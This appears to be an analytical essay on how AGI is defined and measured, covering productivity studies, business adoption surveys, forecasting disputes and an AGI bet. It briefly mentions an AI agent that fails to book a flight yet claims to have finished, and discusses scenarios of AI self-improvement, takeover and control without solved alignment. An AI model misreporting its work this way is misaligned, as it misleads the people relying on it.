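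If two people disagree only because one means work(able) and the other means work(done), productivity figures can't settle their dispute. The person who means work(done) can say that AGI hasn't arrived, whatever the reason. The figures matter to people who disagree about work(able), because weak economic effects might be a sign that the systems can't do the work. Whether they are depends on why the effects are weak.

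### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the systems lack abilities that jobs require. They do well on tasks that someone has already specified and separated from the rest of a job, but doing a whole job also involves, for example, learning from last month's mistakes. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work, so test scores make the systems look more useful than they are. If missing abilities are the cause, employers who try hard to hand over whole jobs will fail and keep their staff. A new model that supplies the missing ability should have large effects quickly, even at firms that change nothing else.

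Another explanation is that the systems are good enough but people and organisations adopt them slowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives examples of each from law. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

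Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, split diffusion further into individual learning and institutional change. People tend to learn to use a product well slowly but predictably. Organisations and laws may also have to change, which is much less predictable because many people have to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everybody can see the problems this causes. If slow adoption explains the gap between capability and output, the benefits of a given model should keep growing for years as people reorganise their work around it, and a better model should make little immediate difference.

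Sceptics about AGI often cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The two found it strange that a disappointing release, GPT-5, won them readers, and said that a breakthrough the next day should not lose them any. Their theory predicts slow impacts even for strong systems, so someone who accepts it can't also treat slow impacts as strong evidence that the systems are weak.

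Patel, who thinks that models can't yet learn on the job, rejects slow adoption as an explanation for the gap. In his December 2025 essay, he argued that if models were really like human employees, they would spread very quickly, because companies hire people all the time and a model would be easier to bring in than a person. The argument seems good for office jobs that people already do remotely, where a new worker needs only an account and some instructions. It is weaker in medicine, where malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation would limit what a hospital could hand over to a machine, however good it was.

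In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but thinks it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. She is right that a slow start is compatible with many futures, so the adoption figures for 2026 can't show that the whole process will take decades.

The remaining explanation is that some steps in a job or production process stay slow however fast the others become. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for a version of this. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a workflow that earlier technologies had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. If bottlenecks are the cause, we should see large gains at some steps, small gains in final output, and unfinished work piling up in between.

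These explanations can all be partly true, and an economist's "bottleneck" is sometimes the same thing as a critic's "missing ability", because a step can be slow when AI can't do it. But a step can also be slow because a regulator takes a year to answer or customers have limited time, in which case the systems may not lack any ability. Whether the two terms describe different things is therefore partly a verbal question too, and it helps to ask of each slow step whether a system that could do it perfectly would be allowed to do it.

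### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, and that AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast. That share now takes s/k, and the rest still takes 1 − s. The whole job takes (1 − s) + s/k, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. When k is very large, s/k is close to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s). If AI does half the work instantly, the job gets done twice as fast, and if it does 80% instantly, five times as fast.

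| Factor k on the affected work | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| no limit | 2 | 5 | 20 |

If AI already does half of a job ten times as fast, making that half instantaneous speeds up the whole job by only another 10%. Extending the tenfold gain to 80% of the job nearly doubles the overall speed. So a model that goes from excellent to superhuman at mathematics, as Astra may have done, can matter less to an employer than one that becomes merely competent at something no model could do before. This is a practical reason to care about how general a model is, whether or not it is called AGI.

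The formula assumes the rest of the job stays the same, but somebody usually has to check the AI's work. Suppose AI does half of a job instantly, and checking that half takes a fifth of the job's original time. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 of its original time, and the speed-up falls from 2 to about 1.4. The formula also assumes that the worker spends the time saved on the slow part of the next job, and that somebody wants the extra output.

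Demirer, Musolff and Yang, three economists, use a more general version for software, which passes through several stages from writing code to releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), they ask how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next when human effort at the next stage stays fixed. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A, the next stage's output grows by

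[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the expression becomes the simple formula, with θ in place of s and A in place of k. When σ is below 1, the ceiling is (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), but when σ is 1 or more there is no ceiling, because enough code could make up for any shortage of reviewers.

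They estimate σ at 0.25. At that value, unlimited output from the earlier stage would multiply the next stage's output by only 1.26 if θ is 0.5 and 1.71 if θ is 0.8, compared with 2 and 5 in the simple formula. These limits are low partly because the model holds human effort at the later stage fixed, whereas a real developer who no longer has to type code could spend more time reviewing it. The economists acknowledge this simplification.

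### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, a code-sharing site, with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. The data cover more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. They checked the method by applying it to the adoption of non-AI coding tools and by confirming that the matched developers had been on similar paths before adoption.

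They followed three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone and return a finished change. The table gives the total effect of adopting all three.

| What the developers produced | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
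| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The developers wrote 17 times as much code and made 180% more commits, but published only 30% more releases. In the simple formula, a 17.3-fold gain in code written, applied to a share s of the work, gives the 1.3-fold gain in releases if s is about a quarter. With that share, writing code faster could never raise the overall gain above about 1.32-fold, so on this rough calculation the developers already have nearly all the gain it can give them.

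The economists also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been bad, or people may have no more time for apps than before. The data don't show which, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

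This is the best evidence for bottlenecks, since the gain shrinks at every step towards the customer. The cause of the bottlenecks is less clear. By the economists' classification, none of the AI tools played any part in assembling or releasing projects, which could mean that the tools can't do that work or that nobody has yet asked them to. If new apps go unused because phone owners are busy, better AI programmers would not change that.

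One employer tried to push past these limits. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm announced that AI should double engineers' productivity, measured by merged pull requests, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm paid for AI tools without a cap, so the researchers think their results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

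The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He's team compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools, and adjusted for anything that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that the tools raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, one of which could have been due to chance. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

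Three months after developers started using AI, their output was 1.51 times what it would otherwise have been, and after nine months it was 1.99 times. Developers may have become better at using the tools with practice, as slow adoption predicts, or the tools may have gained new abilities, since Anthropic released three better models during the same months. When the researchers tried to separate the two causes, they included an invented model release in August 2025 as a check. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the data fit both explanations.

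The bottleneck appeared at code review. Pull requests across the firm rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The firm responded by relying more on AI review. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes later reverted did not rise.

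The researchers warn that once review becomes lenient, the number of changes that pass it is no longer comparable with earlier counts, so the bottleneck may not have eased as much as it appears to have. They also have no data on faults that customers met later or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. Spending on Claude Code, the firm's main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

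With AI, output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The gap might reflect a missing ability of the kind Patel complains about, since old software often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, which may be easier for the models, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

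The two studies are compatible, though one reports a doubling and the other a gain of 30%. The study by He and colleagues measured output only up to pull requests, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains. Nobody has published what happened to the firm's releases or revenue.

### What companies report

Surveys of companies cover far more than software, but they mostly record what managers believe. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it had improved their own productivity.

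All three explanations fit this pattern. The agents may be too new to have affected profits, they may be speeding up steps that didn't matter, or they may not be very good. Profit is also a poor measure of what a technology can do. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition will pass most of the saving on to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a worse outcome in law and scientific research, where rivals may use their extra capacity mainly to outdo each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

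About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant. They were more likely to have redesigned their workflows than to have inserted AI into existing ones. This supports slow adoption as an explanation, since it suggests that the same technology pays off once a firm reorganises around it. But successful firms may find it easier to reorganise for reasons unrelated to AI, and McKinsey has an interest in the finding because it sells advice on reorganising.

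Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine executives in ten said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Even if they are right, the gain would be hard to see in the national figures. American productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third, and changes of that size between quarters are normal.

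The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. It is hard to see how so little use could transform a firm, even if AI already matches human intelligence, as some people say.

### What counts as adoption

Estimates of how many businesses have adopted AI vary so much that "adoption", like "AGI", needs to be defined. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Using the same survey, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts the share at 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees. He warns against comparing these figures with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau changed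 its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of 2,473 small businesses that had been through its training programme used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

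| What the survey counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully integrated AI into core operations | Graduates of Goldman's programme, August 2026 | 15% |
| Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | US businesses (Census), autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| Paid for an AI product or service | Businesses in FRED Blog's data, September 2026 | over 50% |
| Actively use AI | Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |
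| Use AI | Graduates of Goldman's programme, August 2026 | 86% |

Two people who disagree about whether businesses have adopted AI at astonishing speed or barely begun may be quoting different rows. Specifying the row would remove most of the disagreement, though the surveys also covered different kinds of firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the lower rows overstate AI's impact. They argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and that the measure should be how many people use AI, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added its first reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes, and the share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both examples are old by the standards of the field.

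The Census series is the most useful of these measures because a broad sample answers the same question every fortnight. It rose by 7.3 percentage points in about eleven months. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by around the end of 2029. This gives some support to slow adoption as an explanation, but the survey doesn't distinguish firms that have yet to adopt AI from firms that tried it and found it inadequate.

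### Telling the explanations apart

Over the next few years, the explanations should lead to visibly different results in at least four places.

| What to watch | If systems lack abilities | If adoption is slow | If bottlenecks remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that keeps the same model for a year | Gains soon level off | Gains keep growing as people reorganise | Gains level off when the slow step reaches its limit |
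| A much better model, with the work organised as before | A jump, if the model has the missing ability | Little change at first | Little change, unless the slow step speeds up |
| New companies built around AI | They hire people for much the same roles as older rivals | They produce far more per worker than older rivals | They pull ahead only where no outside constraint applies |
| Where people's time goes | Redoing or finishing what the AI did | Much as before, because they seldom use the tools | Waiting for, or working on, the slow step |

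New companies may be the quickest test of whether slow adoption explains the gap between capability and output. They have no old habits to unlearn or old software to maintain, so if the systems can already do most office work, start-ups with a handful of employees should soon be competing with firms of several hundred. If founders with unlimited access to the best agents still need to hire ordinary numbers of people, slow adoption becomes a poor explanation for the gap in office work.

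A large firm could run an experiment to separate the effect of a better model from that of better organisation, which He's team couldn't do because the two arrived together. When a new model comes out, the firm could give it to a random half of its teams and leave the others with the old one. Within each group, it could give a random half of the teams time and authority to reorganise their work. The firm would have to measure finished products or revenue for at least a year. Even then, an experiment inside one firm would miss gains that depend on new laws or on customers changing their habits.

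Researchers could also repeat the study by Demirer and colleagues on the agents of 2026, which can do more of the later stages. If releases and use catch up with code, the bottleneck was work that AI couldn't yet do or that nobody had given it. If releases rise but use stays flat, the limit is probably demand, which better programming agents won't increase.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the remaining barriers are not technological. They expect this claim to be tested much more sharply once agents cross the thresholds of ability needed for large effects in particular fields, and they plan to track when that happens. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They doubt that anyone will necessarily know whether "AGI" has been built, even afterwards, partly because the concept is so imprecise. That doubt need not apply to work(able), which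 could be tested one occupation at a time by asking employers to choose between a person's work and a machine's, at equal cost and without knowing which was which.

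## What opponents still dispute when they share a vocabulary

People who argue about AGI on X seldom agree on a definition first. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, agreed on one with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, forecasters usually presented as their opponents. Those three had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The two camps described their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

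The article grew out of a two-day workshop at CSET that July, which Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. The group looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and was surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views.

### A definition both sides accepted

People use "strong AGI" in different senses, so the article defines it as roughly "humans in the cloud", AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything a person can, but faster and more cheaply. This definition is far more demanding than the senses in which Brockman and Chen say that AGI has arrived, and nobody in either camp thought that strong AGI existed. It therefore doesn't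 settle whether Astra is AGI, but it lets the two camps discuss when strong AGI will come and what will happen then.

All five expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI exists, with people moving to other tasks as machines take over their old ones. They agree that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because another part would become the bottleneck. They also agree that nothing would be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. All five think AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

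They also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3 too. By September 2026, Astra had practically done so on ARC-AGI-3, at least with the more generous harness, though it still missed many questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but would not get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then claim to have finished.

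One shared forecast in the article, that AI systems in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, already looks doubtful. In 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Whether these results refute the forecast depends partly on whether the proofs hold up and partly on what "independently" means, which the article doesn't define. Opponents who share a vocabulary can fail to notice that a new word is ambiguous until they have to apply it to a case.

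The remaining points of agreement are mostly about policy. Both camps think that nobody has solved alignment (training AI systems to behave in line with human values), that today's systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that developers should be open about safety and submit to independent audits. They want governments to build expertise, and they think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that it would be dangerous if a company's AI improved very rapidly in secret.

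The table shows what they still dispute.

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively | Not soon, and too far off to foresee reasonably |
| How will it arrive? | Through current methods, much faster once AI automates AI research | Through a long feedback loop with the real world, not in a laboratory |
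| How much do benchmark scores show about work? | Some are important evidence, despite a real gap | Much less; people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| When will systems stop making bizarre errors? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| Can people control advanced AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will help to manage it |

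Narayanan and Kapoor predict that no model will do people's jobs as well as they do until it has had a long period of use in the real world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues doubt that. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so the same model might qualify in one setting and not in another. But their prediction can be stated without the word "AGI", and we can find out whether it is right without deciding what AGI is a property of.

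The dates in the table have since moved. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, which they had pushed back by the time of the joint article. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the title reflects their median, they may no longer accept the joint claim that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Their changes of mind are a sign that the dispute is substantive, since events that change a forecast wouldn't change what somebody means by a word.

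### The quarrel over "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "normal technology" is itself disputed. They think that AI may eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines did most physical ones. Some readers call the phrase a misnomer, arguing that a world where chief executives leave their big decisions to AI would be far from normal. Defenders answer that "normal" was never supposed to mean mundane or predictable.

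If both sides stop using the word "normal", little remains of this argument. Critics of the name "normal technology" can accept that AI will spread over decades while people stay in control, and still think the eventual result will be very strange. Narayanan and Kapoor needn't deny that.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, has a similar word in its title but makes a different objection. It argues that AI is so general and so like a human assistant that people adopt it without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals' slow adoption of specialised prediction tools. This is a factual dispute about how fast AI spreads and which users matter. So two people can both reject the word "normal", one because the result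 would be so strange and the other because it would come so soon.

### Research that speeds itself up

The AI Futures Project called self-improvement its "key point of disagreement" with Narayanan and Kapoor. It expected AI systems to begin improving their successors within two to ten years, with each generation speeding up work on the next. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the subject less space because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so that even very fast progress in the laboratory would affect the outside world slowly.

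Part of the exchange was verbal. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no such moment, since the curves in its own model are all smooth, though they become very steep. The word "gradual" therefore doesn't distinguish the two camps, which disagree about whether each speed-up leads to another.

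Invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next generation of models, and each generation does part of the work on its successor. Let *b* be the number of months that no model can shorten, such as time spent waiting for outside approval or real-world data, and suppose that the rest shrinks by a fifth each time. Generation *n*, counting from zero, then takes

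T(n) = b + (12 − b) × 0.8^n months.

If b is zero, the times are 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and they add up to only 60 months however many generations there are. This is why people speak of an explosion, though nobody believes that a company could fit infinitely many generations into five years. If b is three months, the first few generations look much the same, but the company can never go faster than four generations a year, so progress would level off at four times its starting speed.

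Narayanan and Kapoor in effect argue for a large b. They point out that researchers in crowded fields tend to herd around popular ideas, that self-driving cars took two decades because developers couldn't safely let them make millions of mistakes, and that much valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, which societies will limit. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken so long because they learn poorly from data, which could improve. It also argues that AI companies can avoid most of the adoption delays found elsewhere, because they face little regulation and already use their own models.

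The driving example shows that two decades is not a fixed requirement, but it does little to show that b is near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also don't bear directly on AI research, where most experiments run on computers. The time and chips needed for large training runs would be a better candidate for b, and neither the driving example nor the hospital example shows how much a cleverer model could reduce them.

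The evidence has changed a good deal since the two camps wrote. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could do only tasks that take seconds. Some tentative extrapolations suggest they will manage projects lasting months by mid-2028. But the paper also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate fits both values of b, because the early generations look similar under either. Successive estimates would be more informative, especially if the speed-up kept growing.

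A reader of the joint article asked what would happen if AI handled 60–70% of research tasks while people still supplied the ideas. Both camps forecast that progress would then accelerate, "but not dramatically so". They could avoid arguing over whether a doubling counts as dramatic by forecasting METR's next figure.

AI researchers outside either camp are split on the same question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave some of them a short argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the chances about even, and 47% thought it unlikely. They all read the same words, so most of this disagreement is probably not verbal. The disagreement also passes Chalmers's counterfactual test, at least on one side, because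 Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

### Ten tasks and a deadline

A bet needs a test and a date as well as a definition. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 to bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
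2. Answer questions about a new novel, including things the text only implies.
3. Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or with a non-expert's guidance.
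7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also with little or no help.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The two men describe four of the tasks as within an ordinary adult's reach, two as needing an expert and four as testing the most proficient people. They left out robotics so that the result wouldn't depend on hardware. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A developer may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

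Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins the bet, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if he has about a 91% chance of winning. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance, according to an undated copy of the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

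How the tasks stand now is hard to say, because the judges have until after the deadline. Marcus's own count for Astra in September was one or two. Four of the tasks have seen clear progress:

- **Games.** Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but the task covers almost any video game.
- **Code.** Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years. But for 90% reliability it expects task lengths of only hours or days. The obstacle is therefore less likely to be 10,000 lines than "reliably" and "bug-free".
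- **Proofs.** OpenAI used Astra to formalise its proposed Navier–Stokes solution. The judges require success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.
- **Discoveries.** A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might qualify, but the judges would have to decide how much Alpöge contributed and whether settling an old conjecture shifts a paradigm.

The proof task also shows that agreeing on a criterion doesn't make it usable. Ernest Davis first framed it to cover arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the challenge worked, the two narrowed it to proofs that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, or that can be reached from there with a limited amount of reading.

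Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one thing that very few humans ever do. A system that did everything on the list except write a prize-worthy book, write a prize-worthy screenplay and make a Nobel-class discovery would score only seven, which is below the threshold. One reader objected that these three tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and Forrester's analysts later made a similar objection.

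Marcus and Brundage can ignore that objection, since both signed the list. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they did not agree that seven would show it had not. If Brundage loses narrowly, he could still say that AGI had arrived, and they might start arguing about the word again. Until then, they disagree only about what AI will be able to do by a certain date.

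### Two descriptions of nearly the same machine

Expert surveys show how much a definition can matter even when nobody is arguing. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". It asked others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

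The researchers put full automation 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence, though the two descriptions are close. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

The same puzzle appears in the 2026 edition of the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives forecasts of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, a gap of 56 years. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, is unsure why the gap is so large but thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. It collected the answers in December 2024, receiving 2,052 replies from the 19,874 addresses it wrote to. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

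Other forecasters answered questions that used different definitions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens before 2100. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports when an earlier group of its forecasters expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task. Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system".

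| What has to happen | Who forecast it | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2028 |
| AI better than humans at every cognitive task | AI Futures Project's forecasters | 2030 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2032 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, late 2024 | 2042 |
| AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
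| The same | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, late 2024 | 2098 |

If definitions explained these dates, more demanding definitions would have later dates. Metaculus's two dates fit that pattern, but the panel's date for non-physical work is later than the researchers' date for all tasks, including physical ones. This probably has more to do with the people than the wording, since the forecasters the AI Futures Project attracts may well expect faster progress than a panel that includes economists.

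The most direct test would give people one definition and ask whether AGI already exists. Cybernews did this in October 2026 with 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. AGI already existed according to 22.3% of them, while 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. This small poll suggests that people can share a definition and still disagree about whether AGI exists now. But "a wide range" and "well-trained" are loose enough to fit several of the senses discussed above, so some of the disagreement may be about how to read the definition.

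### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Statisticians have a formula for separating differences between groups from differences within them. Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. If forecasters use several definitions, the law of total variance says that

total variance = average variance within each definition + variance between the definitions' means.

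With Y as the forecast and D as the definition, Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | D)] + Var(E[Y | D]). If everyone adopted one definition, the second term would disappear and the first would remain.

The numbers in this table are invented. In each case, three people forecast how many years away AGI is under definition A, and three others do so under definition B.

| | Forecasts under A | Forecasts under B | Within definitions | Between definitions | Total | Share from definitions |
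|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 60, 80 | 166.7 | 400 | 566.7 | 71% |
| Case 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 20, 40, 60 | 266.7 | 25 | 291.7 | 9% |

In case 1 the means are 20 and 60 years, each 20 years from the overall mean of 40, so the variance between definitions is 20² = 400. The variances within A and B are 66.7 and 266.7, which average 166.7. Agreeing on a definition would remove most of the spread. In case 2 it would remove hardly any, although the six people's answers still range from 10 to 60 years.

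Real answers don't fit the formula so neatly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw data from the 2023 survey. Among respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Those few answers would almost entirely determine a variance calculated in years.

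Taking logarithms of the answers reduces the effect of such outliers. When the question was about every task, the median answer was 20 years, with a 15th percentile of 7 and an 85th of 50. When it was about every occupation, the median was 70 years, with a 15th percentile of 20 and an 85th of 200. If we assume that the logarithms follow a bell curve and give the two questions equal weight, the difference in definitions accounts for roughly 27% of the spread. The other three quarters or so is among people who answered the same question.

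This estimate is rough because other features of the survey also changed the answers. When asked how long it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 50%, the median respondent said 20 years. When asked for the chance in 20 years' time, the median respondent said 30%, even though the definition was the same. The calculation uses only the first form of the question. Using both would add variation that comes from neither the definition nor a difference of opinion about AI.

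AI Impacts randomly assigned its two definitions to respondents, so similar groups answered each and we can compare the results. We can't compare dates from different surveys in the same way, because the definition, the respondents and the year all differ. Forecasts that leave out people who expect AGI never to arrive, or not before 2100, will also have less spread than forecasts that include them.

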